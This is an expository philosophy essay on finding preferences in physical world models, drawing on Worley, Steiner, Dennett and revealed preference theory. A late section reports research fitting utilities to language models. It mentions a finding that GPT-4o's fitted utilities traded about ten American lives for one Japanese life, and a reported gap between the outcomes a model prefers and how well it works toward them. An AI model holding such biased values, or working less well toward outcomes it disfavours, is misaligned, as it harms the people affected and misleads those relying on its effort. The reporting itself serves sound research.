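# Representing preferences and higher-order preferences in a purely physical model of the world

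## A world model that contains regularities but no values

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, such as tea above coffee. Economics, decision theory and much of moral philosophy start from preferences, but physics does not use them. A physical world model describes the world as states and the rules or frequencies by which those states follow one another, and it labels no state or rule "wanted" or "valued". Yet people have preferences, and people are physical systems. Something in a complete physical description of a person should therefore correspond to her liking tea better than coffee, and to her wishes about her own likings, such as a wish to stop craving cigarettes. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several candidates, and they disagree about which is right.

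More precise measurement does not remove the difficulty. A list of the positions of all the particles in a tea drinker's brain still contains only positions, not a preference for tea.

### States and rules

*Laws of Physics* (Chen, 2023) divides a well-formulated physical theory into an account of what exists and a set of laws for how it behaves. Its example is a Newtonian world of N particles, each with a mass and a position. The state of that world at one moment is a list of 3N numbers, three coordinates for each particle, plus the masses, which never change. A history is the path that the list traces over time. The theory consists only of this account of the particles and the laws that determine which paths are physically possible.

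The problem of preference already arises in much simpler worlds. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses what he calls a cellular system. It generalises the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under a fixed rule. A cellular system has three ingredients:

- C, a set of cells;
- S, a finite set of states that a cell can have, for instance "on" and "off";
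- d, the update rule, a function that takes the states of all the cells at one step and returns their states at the next.

A state of the world assigns a member of S to every cell in C. A history starts from some initial state h(0), and the rule d determines each later state from the one before it, so h(n) = d(h(n − 1)). An object, which Oesterheld calls a "structure", is a finite set of cells together with their states at some moment. His rule is deterministic, which keeps the formalism short. A probabilistic rule would assign a probability to each possible next state.

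The best-known cellular automaton is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a square grid has eight neighbours and is either alive or dead. According to Stanford University's *Conway's Game of Life* (2008), a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with two or three living neighbours stays alive, and every other living cell dies. On an otherwise dead grid, a horizontal row of three living cells becomes vertical at the next step. The middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, the two end cells have one each and die, and the cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come to life. The following step makes the row horizontal again, and it keeps alternating as long as no other living cells come near it.

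In Stanford's explanation, a cell with too few living neighbours dies "of loneliness". The phrase is memorable, but the rule only involves counting neighbours, and it would work just as well if "alive" and "dead" were replaced with 1 and 0. Nothing in C, S or d makes it better for a cell to be alive. Likewise, anyone who claims that the row is trying to get back to the horizontal would need to explain which facts about C, S and d make that true.

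### The agent-environment model

Economics and game theory rarely face this question because their standard model has the answer built in. In that model, an agent sends an action to an environment at each step, and the environment returns an observation and, in many versions, a reward. The modeller decides at the outset who the agents are and gives each a utility function. A game theorist, for example, fills in the payoff table before the players move.

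*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are parts of the world they act on, illustrates the standard model with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He gets information only through the screen and acts only through the controller. Since he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself as one of its objects. The survey contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she wants to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, and can reason about and alter herself. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and her choice of action is itself a fact about the environment.

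Oesterheld calls the standard model "dualist" because the agent's thinking takes place outside the physics of the world. He still credits economists and game theorists with very useful formal versions of utilitarianism, such as John Harsanyi's, which adds up the utilities of a known set of people. Those results hold when we already know who the people are and what they want. They leave open which objects in a purely physical world are agents and what utility function a given object has.

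The problem also arises in ordinary cases, such as pain. *Values*, a short online entry on the theory of agents, points out that people have preferences about pain, which is a state inside the person. An outcome that someone cares about can therefore be part of the agent rather than its environment.

Labelling a structure in the Game of Life "agent, with utility function u" does not add preferences to the model in purely physical terms, because the label would be a new basic term alongside C, S and d. Two worlds could then have the same rule and match in every cell at every step, yet differ in what their inhabitants want. Anyone who thinks that preferences are a physical matter has to deny that this is possible, and so has to derive the label from the cells.

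### What it means to hold only regularities

A regularity is a pattern in which some events reliably or frequently accompany others. The most austere account of a world that contains only particular events and their regularities is Humeanism about laws of nature, loosely named after David Hume. *How to Be Humean* (Ismael 2015) quotes its best-known modern defender, David Lewis, who describes the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". On this view, laws summarise the mosaic rather than govern it, and the best summary balances simplicity with strength, which is how much it implies about what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* contrasts a system that takes every truth as an axiom, which is as strong as possible but extremely complicated, with one whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 4, which is simple but implies almost nothing. In a Game of Life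 world, the mosaic is the full record of every cell at every step. The neighbour-counting rule clearly counts as a law because it takes only a few lines to state and yields the entire record from the first frame.

Many true generalisations are not laws. In Chen's example, every coin in someone's pocket is silver, but it does not follow that a copper coin would have been silver if it had been in that pocket. People's habits are more than coincidences like this one, but unlike the law of gravitation, they can break.

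Other philosophers, including Chen, hold that laws govern events by constraining what can happen, and that this is why the patterns exist. Ismael does not argue for governing laws, but she denies that a statement of law means the same as a summary of events. Different sets of laws can permit the same course of events, so a claim about the laws must go beyond a report of the events. She compares the Humean's mistake to that of the behaviourists, who correctly saw that behaviour is the evidence for mental states but wrongly concluded that talk of mental states is complicated talk about behaviour.

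In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Dewar and Weatherall (2026) raise a more practical objection, based on experiments that deliberately create situations that have never occurred before. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted placed a compass needle parallel to a wire, ran a current through the wire and saw the needle turn. Earlier experimenters had at most tried the perpendicular arrangement, where nothing happens. Dewar and Weatherall argue that if laws only summarise events, a summary of the cases so far gives no reason to expect anything in particular of a new one. Humeans can reply that experiments and their results are also part of the mosaic, so the best summary covers them too. Dewar and Weatherall accept that experiments and their results are part of the mosaic, but argue that this does not explain why anyone should trust the summary before the experiment.

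Physical laws contain nothing about what anyone wants, whether they govern particles or summarise what particles do. The dispute between these two views matters for a different reason. It is doubtful whether a summary of what compass needles have done can support conclusions about what they would do in new circumstances, and the same doubt applies to a summary of what a person has done.

### Preference, utility function, policy

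The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". "X is better than Y" is not a preference, because it names no agent, and neither is "A likes X", because it makes no comparison.

Decision theorists usually add two conditions. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The standard argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A and swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, she ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. Actual people may still have circular rankings, so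 a method that always extracts a complete and transitive ranking from a physical system may be imposing some of that structure.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, 2 for smoking and 1 for abstaining express the same ranking as 200 and −5. Under uncertainty, the sizes of the numbers matter too. *Values* gives the example of choosing between going left, which leaves the world as it is, and going right, which may make it better or worse. Ranking the three outcomes is not enough to settle the choice, because the agent also needs probabilities and some measure of how much better or worse the world would be.

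A utility function is a way of representing preferences, and a system can have preferences without storing a table of utilities. In Oesterheld's cellular worlds, an outcome is an entire history, so a utility function assigns a number to every possible history of the world.

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to what a system does, or to the probabilities of its possible actions. Alexei's policy maps everything he has seen and done so far to his next button press. A thermostat has a policy too. Once someone has decided which structure is the system and what counts as a situation, the policy is an ordinary physical fact about what follows what. The preference behind it is harder to identify, because a person may light cigarettes just as often whether the motive is enjoyment, craving or mere habit.

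A higher-order preference, which many writers call a "meta-preference", is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. The idea owes much to a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and addiction is its usual illustration. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking and a lazy person who would prefer not to prefer avoiding work. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* also uses a smoker as its clear-cut case.

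### What someone prefers and what is worth preferring

A woman's preference for smoking over abstaining is a fact about her, but no number of facts about her can settle whether smoking is worth preferring without a further premise about what matters. The point goes back to Hume, who complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step.

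That a person has a preference is a fact about them, even though the preference is itself an evaluation and may be unsound. In the same way, it can be a fact that someone believes something false. A correct physical account of preference would describe a cruel person's preferences as accurately as a kind person's.

Oesterheld's paper addresses both a descriptive question and a moral one. He first infers what goals a physical structure has, then proposes, as a moral principle, that the sum of everyone's satisfaction should be as large as possible. A reader can accept the inference without accepting the principle. Finding preferences in a physical model is a purely descriptive problem.

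### Two smokers

In a hypothetical example, Paula has cigarettes at hand on 100 evenings and smokes on 80 of them. When someone offers her a pill that ends the craving, she takes it 9 times out of 10. Nora also smokes on 80 of 100 such evenings, but she never takes the pill.

The figures are compatible with more than one account of what the women prefer. Most people would say that both women prefer to smoke on most evenings, and that Paula also prefers not to have that preference, while Nora is content with hers. But Nora may hate her craving and distrust pills, and Paula may take the pill to please whoever is offering it. The 20 evenings without a cigarette could also be lapses, successes, or evenings when the craving was weak.

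A physical model of the two women would contain all these events, down to each hand movement and neuron firing, and the frequencies 0.8, 0.9 and 0, but not the words "craving", "content" or "lapse". A construction is a procedure that starts from such a model and ends with a statement of who prefers what. It has to pass five tests.

1. It finds the agent. Nothing in the model marks off the particles that make up Paula from those of her armchair, and the procedure has to draw that line or explain why it needs none.
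2. It gives the right preferences. It should not credit a boulder with a fondness for valleys, and where there is good independent reason to think that someone wants a thing, it should agree.
3. It handles new situations. Paula's record covers evenings with cigarettes at hand. A preference should also bear on what she would do if the price doubled, or if someone stepped in and hid the packet.
4. It tells the two smokers apart. The evenings alone cannot do this, since 80 out of 100 is 80 out of 100. The difference has to come from the pill, or from something inside the two women, and it has to come out as a difference in higher-order preference and not merely as a taste for pills.
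5. It uses no hidden value terms. Suppose someone defines Paula's real preferences as those she acts on when she is not making a mistake. The definition sounds descriptive, but to call an action a mistake is already to assume what she was after. "Reward", "goal", "error" and "rational" all need a physical definition before the procedure may use them, for the same reason that "loneliness" explains nothing about a cell with one living neighbour.

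## Preferences as statistical regularities in behaviour

The simplest way to find preferences in a physical model is to count how often an agent does something when it has the chance. Paula smoked on 80 of the 100 evenings when she had cigarettes at hand, so on this account her preference for smoking is just that frequency, 0.8. G Gordon Worley, who works on aligning AI with human values, set out a version of this idea in January 2020 and condensed it later that year.

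### Worley's model

Worley's four-step account puts choices before preferences. Most people think a preference comes first and produces the choice, as when Paula lights a cigarette because she wants one.

1. People are physical parts of the world and cause events in it. This is acting.
2. Some physical process in a person leads to one action and not another. Each output of this decision-generating process is a decision. The process depends on the person's whole history, and no simplified version of it gives the same output in every case.
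3. Many decisions together form a pattern. A preference is that pattern, a probability distribution over decisions.
4. A meta-preference is a probability distribution over preferences.

In this model preferences come causally after decisions, much as a batting average comes after the innings. The average summarises what the batsman has done and helps to predict what he will do next, but it does not cause him to score runs. Worley argues that all animals make decisions, however little they know about themselves. A decision-generating process can therefore run without containing anything that represents a preference.

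Worley makes one exception, for agents that observe their own preferences. Suppose Paula keeps a tally of her evenings and is shocked to find 80 marks on it. The tally is now part of her surroundings, like the price of cigarettes, and it may affect what she does on evening 101. Here a preference does come before a decision, although she would have gone on deciding without the tally. Worley suspects that such self-observation also makes the usual picture convincing, because knowing one's preferences feels like knowing how one decides.

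Theorists want preferences both to describe what people do and to obey conditions such as transitivity, but Worley thinks no single thing can do both well. If preferences are only patterns in behaviour, they can violate those conditions whenever the behaviour does. The model also implies that nobody can change a preference directly. A pill that ends Paula's craving alters the process that produces her behaviour, and the 0.8 falls as a result. In the condensed version, Worley added that a person's values are the inputs to this process, and guessed that these inputs are valence, the brain's positive or negative rating of its options. Critics replied that a process and the pattern in its output belong to different levels of description, so neither causes the other.

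### Revealed preference

Economists had taken much the same approach eight decades earlier. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Most economists then thought nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observable choices alone. He placed consistency conditions on those choices. Under one simple condition, someone who takes X when Y is available does not take Y on another occasion when X is available. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the conditions in 1950 and showed that they then had the same implications for demand as the older theory of utility. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed.

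Paula's behaviour violates the simple condition. On each of 100 evenings, she could smoke or abstain, and she did each at least 20 times. A strict revealed preference theorist has to call her indifferent, assume that her preferences changed from evening to evening, or describe the evenings in more detail. Worley's probability distributions require none of this, though he granted that his model is to some extent a more detailed version of revealed preference.

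The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She argues that the preferences in decision theory are best read as redescriptions of what people choose or would choose. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or after long thought. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory that doesn't specify the mechanism behind choices can cover all these cases, provided the choices are consistent.

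This generality suits a physical model, which has to deal with whatever systems it contains. The construction also passes the fifth test, the ban on hidden value terms, more easily than any rival, because a frequency is just one count of events divided by another. Two observers who agree on what counts as an evening and as smoking will both get 0.8, whatever they think about cigarettes or minds.

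What counts as choosing a given option depends on what the agent believes. Beck retells Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. An observer who writes down "chose wasabi" will badly mispredict her next meal. Beck concludes that preferences cannot be identical with choices, since nobody can infer one from the other without knowing what the person believes. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that preference is still choice, and that the theorist need only concede that the options must be described in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. This concession matters little in economics but is a bigger problem for a physical model, because neither "believes that it is avocado" nor "prefers avocado" is a basic term of physics.

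### From frequencies to utilities

Counting yields a frequency, but decision theorists usually want a utility function. The logit choice model connects them. It assumes that people choose options with higher utility more often, though not always, according to this rule:

P(smoke) = exp(u(smoke)) / [exp(u(smoke)) + exp(u(abstain))]

Dividing the probability of smoking by the probability of abstaining cancels the denominators and leaves exp(u(smoke) − u(abstain)). Taking logarithms then gives:

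u(smoke) − u(abstain) = ln [P(smoke) / P(abstain)] = ln (0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Paula and Nora both get 1.39. Someone who smoked on half her evenings would get ln 1, which is 0, meaning she is indifferent. Only the difference between the two utilities is meaningful, because adding 5 to both leaves every probability unchanged.

The unit comes from an assumption about randomness. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) mentions two classic models of paired comparison. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model is the logit rule for two options in another notation. In Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, the utility of each option fluctuates around an average, and the person takes whichever is higher at the moment of choice. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, Paula's 80 per cent corresponds to a difference of 1.19, whereas the logit rule gives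 1.39 for the same evenings.

With three or more options, logit utilities can predict choices that have not been observed. Suppose that Paula smokes four times as often as she goes without nicotine when those are her options, and that when she has no cigarettes, she goes without three times as often as she uses a nicotine patch. The utility differences add up to ln 4 + ln 3 = ln 12, so the model predicts that if she must choose between cigarettes and patches, she will smoke 12 times out of 13, or about 92 per cent of the time. This prediction may be false, in which case no set of logit utilities fits her behaviour. The best argument that attributing utilities to a person is a substantial claim about them is that many conceivable patterns of choice fit no utility function.

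The logarithm of the odds gives no finite strength for a preference when a person always or never makes a choice. Nora never takes the pill, so her odds of taking it are 0, and the logarithm of 0 is not finite. Any sufficiently large dislike fits her record equally well, so a statistician has to add an assumption to estimate its strength.

### Rain is regular too

In a town where it rains on 80 days out of 100, the same formula gives rain a utility 1.39 higher than dry weather. A stone falls every time someone lets go of it, so the formula gives falling an infinitely higher utility than not falling. The alternating row of three cells in the Game of Life is horizontal at half of all steps and vertical at the other half, so the formula gives both orientations the same utility. Frequencies alone thus fail the first two tests, because they don't identify which systems are agents and they imply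 that boulders prefer valleys.

Strictly, Worley's definition does not have this consequence, because it covers only decisions, and rain doesn't make decisions. But it then needs a physical definition of "decision" that applies to Paula and not to the weather. Worley describes deciding as the process that leads to one possible action instead of another. In a deterministic world every state has exactly one successor, so "possible" cannot mean "permitted by the laws, given the present state". One critic objected that the idea that a system could have acted differently is part of how we describe agents and is not fundamentally physical. Worley agreed that his account was a first pass with a good deal of hand-waving, and he had deliberately left aside where an agent's boundary lies.

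Thoma requires something more specific, that the agent respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its situation. Stones don't meet this requirement on any ordinary understanding of "registers". Thermostats seem to meet it, and some people will accept that result. Whether a system registers its surroundings depends on how it works or how it would behave in other conditions, so we can't determine this just by counting what it has done.

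### Coffee one day, tea the next

Thoma's own main example creates a difficulty for inferring preferences from behaviour. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both drinks available each time. He knows that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. If he describes the outcomes only as "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", her choices are inconsistent unless she is indifferent. But he knows that she is not indifferent, because she would have chosen the same drink each day even if he had mislaid it and she had to look for it.

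The remedy is to describe the outcomes in more detail, such as coffee with no meeting or tea before a meeting. To cover more mornings, he would have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is in the room. The detailed preferences are consistent, but each applies only to its own circumstances, and none is the simple preference for coffee over tea that her friends would mention.

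The same thing happens to Paula's frequency. Suppose that seven yes-or-no facts affect whether she smokes, such as whether she has company, has eaten, or has had a bad day. These define 128 kinds of evening, but her record has only 100 evenings. Many kinds never occur in it, and many of the rest occur once, so her smoking frequency for them is 0 or 1. In the extreme case, the exact physical state of the room never recurs, and the full description gives a consistent list of single events but no statistics. Worley's condensed notes contain a shorter version of this dilemma, in which a general preference for cake over cookies can easily become inconsistent, while a preference for cake at this precise moment implies little about the next moment.

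Economists deal with this by assuming a form for the utility function and estimating its few parameters from the observed choices. They might assume, for instance, that company adds the same amount to the utility of smoking whether or not Paula has eaten. With seven such amounts and a starting value, there are eight parameters, and 100 evenings may well be enough to estimate them. This often works. But the assumption that the effects add up is a hypothesis about how the decision-generating process responds to circumstances. It does not come from the frequencies, and predictions about a doubled price or a hidden packet depend on it. The construction therefore fails the third test if it uses only the frequencies.

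### Whether a pattern can explain a choice

If Paula's preference for smoking is just the fact that she usually smokes, then "she smoked because she prefers smoking" seems to mean "she smoked because she usually does". Beck raises this objection to revealed preference theory, arguing that nothing causes itself, yet economists routinely cite preferences as causes of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, take the opposing view that preferences are as real as electrons, which scientists also cannot observe directly but use to explain what they observe.

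Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection rests on a mistaken view of explanation. She holds that we explain an event by fitting it into a pattern that covers many others. Thoma quotes an older version of this reply from the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain even though map-makers construct it from the terrain alone. A map helps people find their way, but it does not explain how a hill came to be in a given place, and someone who asks why Paula smoked last night usually wants to know what led her to smoke.

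Worley can accept that preferences don't explain choices, because in his model the decision-generating process does that. But the word "preference" then no longer refers to what most people use it for. Thoma's view departs less from ordinary usage, because she denies only that the finely described preferences in decision-theoretic models are mental states. Her flatmate's explanation cites ordinary attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee and wanting to stay calm before a meeting, and Thoma accepts that these are mental states that explain what people do. She thinks a behavioural model is useful partly because it helps observers infer such attitudes.

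Her defence may well succeed for economics, but it gives little support to the idea that an ordinary liking for coffee is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour. A physical account of preference has to find such ordinary likings. Behaviour is at best evidence for them, and inferring likings from behaviour also requires a normative assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation does not supply. A theorem about separating an agent's wants from how well it pursues them shows that behaviour establishes little about those wants without such an assumption.

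### The two smokers

On any given evening, Nora and Paula each smoke with probability 0.8 and abstain with probability 0.2. Worley defines a meta-preference as a distribution over preferences. Each woman's preference between smoking and abstaining has never changed, so each has a distribution that puts all of the probability on "smokes 80 per cent of the time". If we consider only their evening decisions, the definition gives Paula, who wants to be rid of the craving, the same meta-preference as Nora, who is content.

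More data on the evenings would not help. Suppose that Paula's preference varies, and that she has a 0.9 chance of smoking in some weeks and 0.7 in others, equally often. Her overall frequency is still 0.8. A statistician could detect the variation from pairs of evenings in the same week, because she would smoke on both evenings 65 per cent of the time (the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.7 × 0.7), against 64 per cent for a woman with a steady 0.8 chance. Her distribution over preferences would now differ from Nora's, but it still would not show whether she wishes to stop. It would show how much her preferences vary, whereas a higher-order preference concerns which of them she would choose to have. Whether a smoker's habit is steady or changes every week, she may or may not want to quit.

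Worley also mentions decisions about decisions, which suggests a more charitable reading. On this reading, a meta-preference is a regularity in the decisions by which a person influences her own later decisions. Taking the pill is such a decision, because it changes the process that produces her evening decisions. Paula takes it 9 times out of 10, so the logit formula puts the utility of taking it ln 9, or about 2.20, above that of refusing it. Nora never takes it. The definition now distinguishes the two women in the right direction, and it still uses only events and their frequencies.

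The repair helps, but it leaves open what it takes for one decision to be about another. One physical criterion is that the act changes the probabilities of later acts of some kind, but a great many acts do that. Moving to a flat far from any shop lowers Paula's chance of smoking even if she moved for the view. If she takes the pill to please whoever is offering it, the pill still lowers that chance, but the regularity reflects a wish to please.

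Observers could look at more kinds of behaviour. If Paula takes the pill when she is alone, gives her cigarettes to a neighbour and pays for a course of hypnosis, a wish to smoke less explains all three more simply than three separate tastes do. But the observers are then using the apparent purpose of her behaviour to choose between explanations of it. Counting decisions about decisions passes the fourth test only if observers also use this evidence of purpose.

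### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can ask a language model, a program that generates text, the same question many times from exactly the same starting point, whereas nobody can put Paula through the same evening a thousand times. They can often also read the probability of each answer directly. Both methods let them observe the distribution over decisions in Worley's third step.

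Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to fit utilities to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". For most experiments they put each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the two options. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they chose which pairs to ask about as they went along, favouring those whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons so far. They then fitted Thurstone's model, with an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome:

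P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular like the stamp collector's preferences. The fitted utilities also predicted answers the researchers had left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing, such as those for GPT-4o that implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

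Mazeika and colleagues also measured something close to meta-preference on the charitable reading. They added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later reverse, and fitted utilities to those as well. Larger models tended more strongly to rank severe reversals below mild ones.

"Utility Engineering" concludes that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Anyone who holds that preferences are regularities in decisions should find this easy to accept, because on that view the claim requires only a coherent pattern. Others will want to know why the models' answers are coherent. The method also mostly records stated preferences, since a model chooses between described outcomes by printing a letter, and the outcome it chooses does not then happen.

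Even counting a model's choices requires interpretation. For some pairs of outcomes, a model answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Taken literally, this is a strong regularity in favour of the letter A. Mazeika and colleagues read it as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids saying so, and they average over both orders to get 50–50. In support, they show that this averaging makes the fitted utilities more accurate on new pairs. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let a model say it was indifferent, and they report that the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* then did not replicate.

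Evidence is mixed on whether language models' preferences stay stable when questions are reworded. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with different phrasings and option labels, and with prompts full of typing errors or unrelated software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these variations. Khan and colleagues got less stable results with other kinds of question. When they reversed the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer, the models' responses often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

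In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same pairwise questions to five models, asked either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 1.2 million decisions, changing the task affected the answers far more than paraphrasing did. When the models ranked 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy, 37 per cent of the comparisons between two tasks showed a significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so greater capability did not make answers more stable here.

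With 50 outcomes of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues used, the broad order of categories stayed the same when the task changed, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size turns ten lives for one into about four for one or 25 for one. Exchange rates are fragile because they depend exponentially on differences in utility. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of N lives as a·ln N + b, with values of a and b for each country. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. If a is 1, changing Δb by 0.9 multiplies the rate by about 2.5.

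This is the same problem as in Thoma's coffee and tea example, with far more data. A single utility function for a model either averages over tasks or ignores them, but if we fit a separate function for each task, we can't predict from them what the model will do in the next one. Trhlik and colleagues take the second approach and treat the fitted utilities as measurements that hold for a particular context. They add that the question asked on its own is another context with its own characteristic answers, not a neutral average of the others.

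Researchers still use the method. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits the same kind of model to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, with every σ fixed at 1. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether such utilities predict anything besides more answers. Its utilities passed the usual check, predicting over 85 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then gave a language model the same writing task twice, as an entry in a competition. If the entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Judges compared over 8,400 such pairs of entries. The paper's subtitle calls the finding "A Utility-Behavior Gap", meaning that a regularity in which outcomes a model picks need not extend to how well it works for them.

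## Preferences as patterns at a higher level of description

In Worley's model, preferences are patterns produced by acting, deciding and the decision-generating process. Charlie Steiner objected to this division in a comment on Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), which condenses the model. He argued that if the model is physical, everything in it is a statistical regularity in the behaviour of a physical system. A complete physical record of Paula's evening includes ions crossing the membranes of her nerve cells, her thumb pressing down and a spark from the lighter, but no entry in it is a decision. Calling one part of the record "deciding" and another "acting" groups a vast number of small events under each label, just as Worley groups 80 evenings of smoking when he calls them a preference.

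Everything physical causes events, so acting must require more than causing events. The agent must also have been able to do something else. No physical feature singles out the decision process, which we find only after we switch to a description that assumes there is one. Preferences are therefore statistical regularities, but this does not distinguish them from anything else in the model.

### One level up

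A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, such as the vocabulary of particles, of neurons, or of beliefs and preferences. A coarse-graining connects two levels by grouping many states at the detailed level into one state at the simpler level. For example, "Paula is smoking" covers countless arrangements of particles, with the cigarette in either hand and the window open or shut.

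Steiner's simple patch is to describe the decision process at one level and preferences at a higher one. A neuroscientist might describe signals in Paula's brain that compete until one of them triggers a movement. At the higher level, we ignore the signals and say she prefers smoking to abstaining.

On this account, preferences are patterns at a higher level of description than decisions, so they come neither causally before decisions nor, as Worley claimed, causally after them. Similarly, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, but the jam is the drivers' braking, described for many cars at once. It is neither an earlier event that makes them brake nor a later one that their braking produces.

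Worley had made an exception for agents that observe their own preferences, like Paula when she counts her tally marks. Steiner can explain such cases without having one level act on another. He says the lower level must include a computation of the model that we would use at the higher level. Some process in Paula's brain computes roughly what an observer would conclude, that she smokes on most evenings and will probably smoke tonight. Like any other physical process, it can affect what her hand does next.

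Steiner also accepts that the brain plausibly computes a single measure, valence, by which it rates most decisions, but he denies that valence is the same thing as human values. Worley had used "values" for a cluster that includes preferences, tastes and intentions, and then applied the word to the inputs of the decision process, which are at too low a level of description for us to speak of preferences.

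Worley conceded that Steiner was probably right that preferences come neither before nor after decisions. He kept the idea of valence because he said it fits well with other things he believes about minds. He also defended his use of the word "values", saying that technical terms had confused people just as much. His main remaining disagreement with Steiner is about what work is left. Steiner thinks that what we want to understand is at the higher level, whereas Worley thinks we also need to know how neurons produce it.

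Steiner's patch places preferences at a higher level of description, but there are countless such levels. We could sort Paula's physical states by her weight, the colour of her jumper, or whether the number of atoms in her left hand is odd. The patch needs a standard for deciding which groupings reveal something real, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed one almost thirty years earlier.

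### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

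Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires, in the fullest sense, if this method makes many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether its predictions come true does not depend on them. The method works on people nearly all the time, and also on fish, clams and chess computers.

Dennett rejects an intentional description of the lectern in the hall where he was speaking because it lets us predict nothing new. We could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent should stay put, and the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

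The word "ought" appears twice in Dennett's method, which is a problem for anyone who wants to avoid hidden value terms. Dennett says to attribute desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and for whatever the system believes is good for it. Following these rules strictly would lead us to expect that Paula, who knows what cigarettes do to her lungs, will not smoke. Dennett allows for harmful desires but says that each one needs a special story.

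A physical account could drop these rules, try every combination of beliefs and desires, and keep whichever best predicts the system's behavior. This would fit Dennett's own definition, under which a system believes something if the belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system. The account would still need a definition of rational action, but this could be a mathematical function from beliefs and desires to actions, with no claim that anyone ought to follow it.

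### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern of any kind as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit record, even if nobody has thought of that description. Its first examples are printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, which makes five black bars, but a random process has spoiled some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A shorter message would be "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ...", listing every spoiled dot. As more dots are spoiled, the list grows until it cancels the saving and the bars are no longer visible.

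Dennett requires a code to work for every possible frame, which rules out the obvious cheat of calling the frame "F" and sending one letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so their names would have to be as long as the dot-by-dot records.

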